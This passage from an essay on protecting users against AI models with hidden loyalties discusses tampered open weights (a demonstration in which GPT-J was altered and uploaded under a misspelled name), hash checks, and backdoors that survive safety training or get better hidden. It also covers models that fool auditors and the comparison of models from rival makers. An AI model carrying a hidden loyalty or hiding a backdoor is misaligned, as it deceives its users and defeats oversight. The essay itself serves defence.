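Someone with no influence over a developer could still download its model, alter it and pass it on as the original. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this with GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Mithril edited the model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", missing the "h". The altered model otherwise behaved normally.

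A cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file's entire contents, catches this kind of substitution. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The holder calculates the hash of her copy and compares it with the one the developer published. For the 671 gigabytes of R1, this takes about 22 minutes on a drive that reads 500 megabytes a second.

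Someone checking a copy of a model against its published hash needs a trustworthy source for that hash. A government that controlled Hugging Face could replace a model and the hash displayed beside it, and the two would still match. Hashes printed in an old article or saved by holders in other countries would expose the change. Wide copying makes tampering harder to hide, because anyone trying to entrench their power would have to corrupt all those records too.

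Quantised files are harder to check because quantising a model changes its contents, so a volunteer's version can't match the developer's hash. A match with the volunteer's published hash shows only that the file is the one the volunteer uploaded. A holder with enough storage can instead verify the original and quantise it herself, or ask someone she trusts to do so. She also needs to check the program that runs the model, because a tampered program could spy on her even if the weights were clean.

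A matching hash gives no evidence about how the developer trained the model. If DeepSeek had put a hidden loyalty into R1 before releasing it, every exact copy would contain that loyalty and still have the correct hash.

### What a closed model's customers cannot check

A newspaper that uses a closed model can test it only by asking it questions, which is roughly the position of the auditors whom Lamerton and Roger's models fooled. The provider can also replace the model without telling anyone. With open weights, researchers who distrust the developer can study the same files for years, retrain the model, and publish what they find. R1's censorship is well documented partly because anyone could run the model without DeepSeek's filters.

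Closed developers have their own advantage because they can inspect the training data and control who has access to it. That may protect customers against an outsider who poisons the data, but not against a developer that wants the model to have the loyalty. For someone worried about an entrencher inside the company, being able to inspect the weights is more useful, even though inspection often fails.

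Retraining a model won't necessarily remove what inspection misses. Earlier research by Anthropic found that backdoors could survive safety training, and that training against them sometimes taught the model to hide them better. So retraining could remove most of a model's political refusals and still leave a hidden loyalty in place.

A user can limit the damage a disloyal model does by running it on a computer with no network connection, where it can't send her files to anyone. It could still mistranslate a document or leave a name out of a summary. A model with access to email and passwords could do far more damage, so she should be most careful when she lets one act on its own.

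### Holding models from rival makers

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* advises governments to buy AI from several vendors, and the same idea applies to a reserve. Suppose each maker's model has a 10% chance of secretly serving the entrencher, independently of the others:

| Models held | At least one is disloyal | Most are disloyal | All are disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
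| 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |

Holding more models makes it more likely that one is disloyal, so they offer protection only if their outputs are compared. If one of three translations of a contract leaves out a clause, the editor knows to check that clause. Comparison works less well for political advice, where honest models may also disagree, and for programs, where a weak model may miss a flaw that a stronger one has hidden. Running several models also takes more time or hardware.

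Models from different makers are often less independent than they seem. DeepSeek built some of its distilled models on Llama and Qwen, and Rakuten built its Japanese model on DeepSeek V3. CrowdStrike found that a Llama model distilled from R1 often had even stronger biases in its code than R1, but Casademunt and colleagues found that it produced far fewer political falsehoods. Four of the leading open developers must follow the same Chinese rules, so holding models from all four would do little for a Chinese dissident.

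Models made in rival countries may also learn from the same text. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), an article in *Nature*, found that commercial models answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than in English. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Opus, according to the *Fortune* article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A government that fills the web with its own version of events can influence the models of companies it doesn't regulate. If there were a 5% chance that a shared source had compromised every model, the chance that most of the editor's three models were disloyal would rise from 2.8% to 7.7%.

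Rivalry still helps, because developers in hostile countries are unlikely to be loyal to the same ruler. It would be hard for an American president to get a hidden loyalty to himself into a DeepSeek model, or for the Chinese government to get one into a Meta model. An opposition in either country would be safest with a reserve that includes strong models from the other country and some from countries aligned with neither. The foreign models might serve a foreign government, but that government would seldom want to keep the opposition's ruler in power.

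Older copies are also safer. An entrencher can't have trained a loyalty into a model published before he had any influence over its developer, and researchers have had longer to find its faults. But the opposition needs new models to keep up with the government, and he has had the best chance to shape those. The editor could give the difficult work to the newer model and use an older one from another country to check as much of that work as it can.
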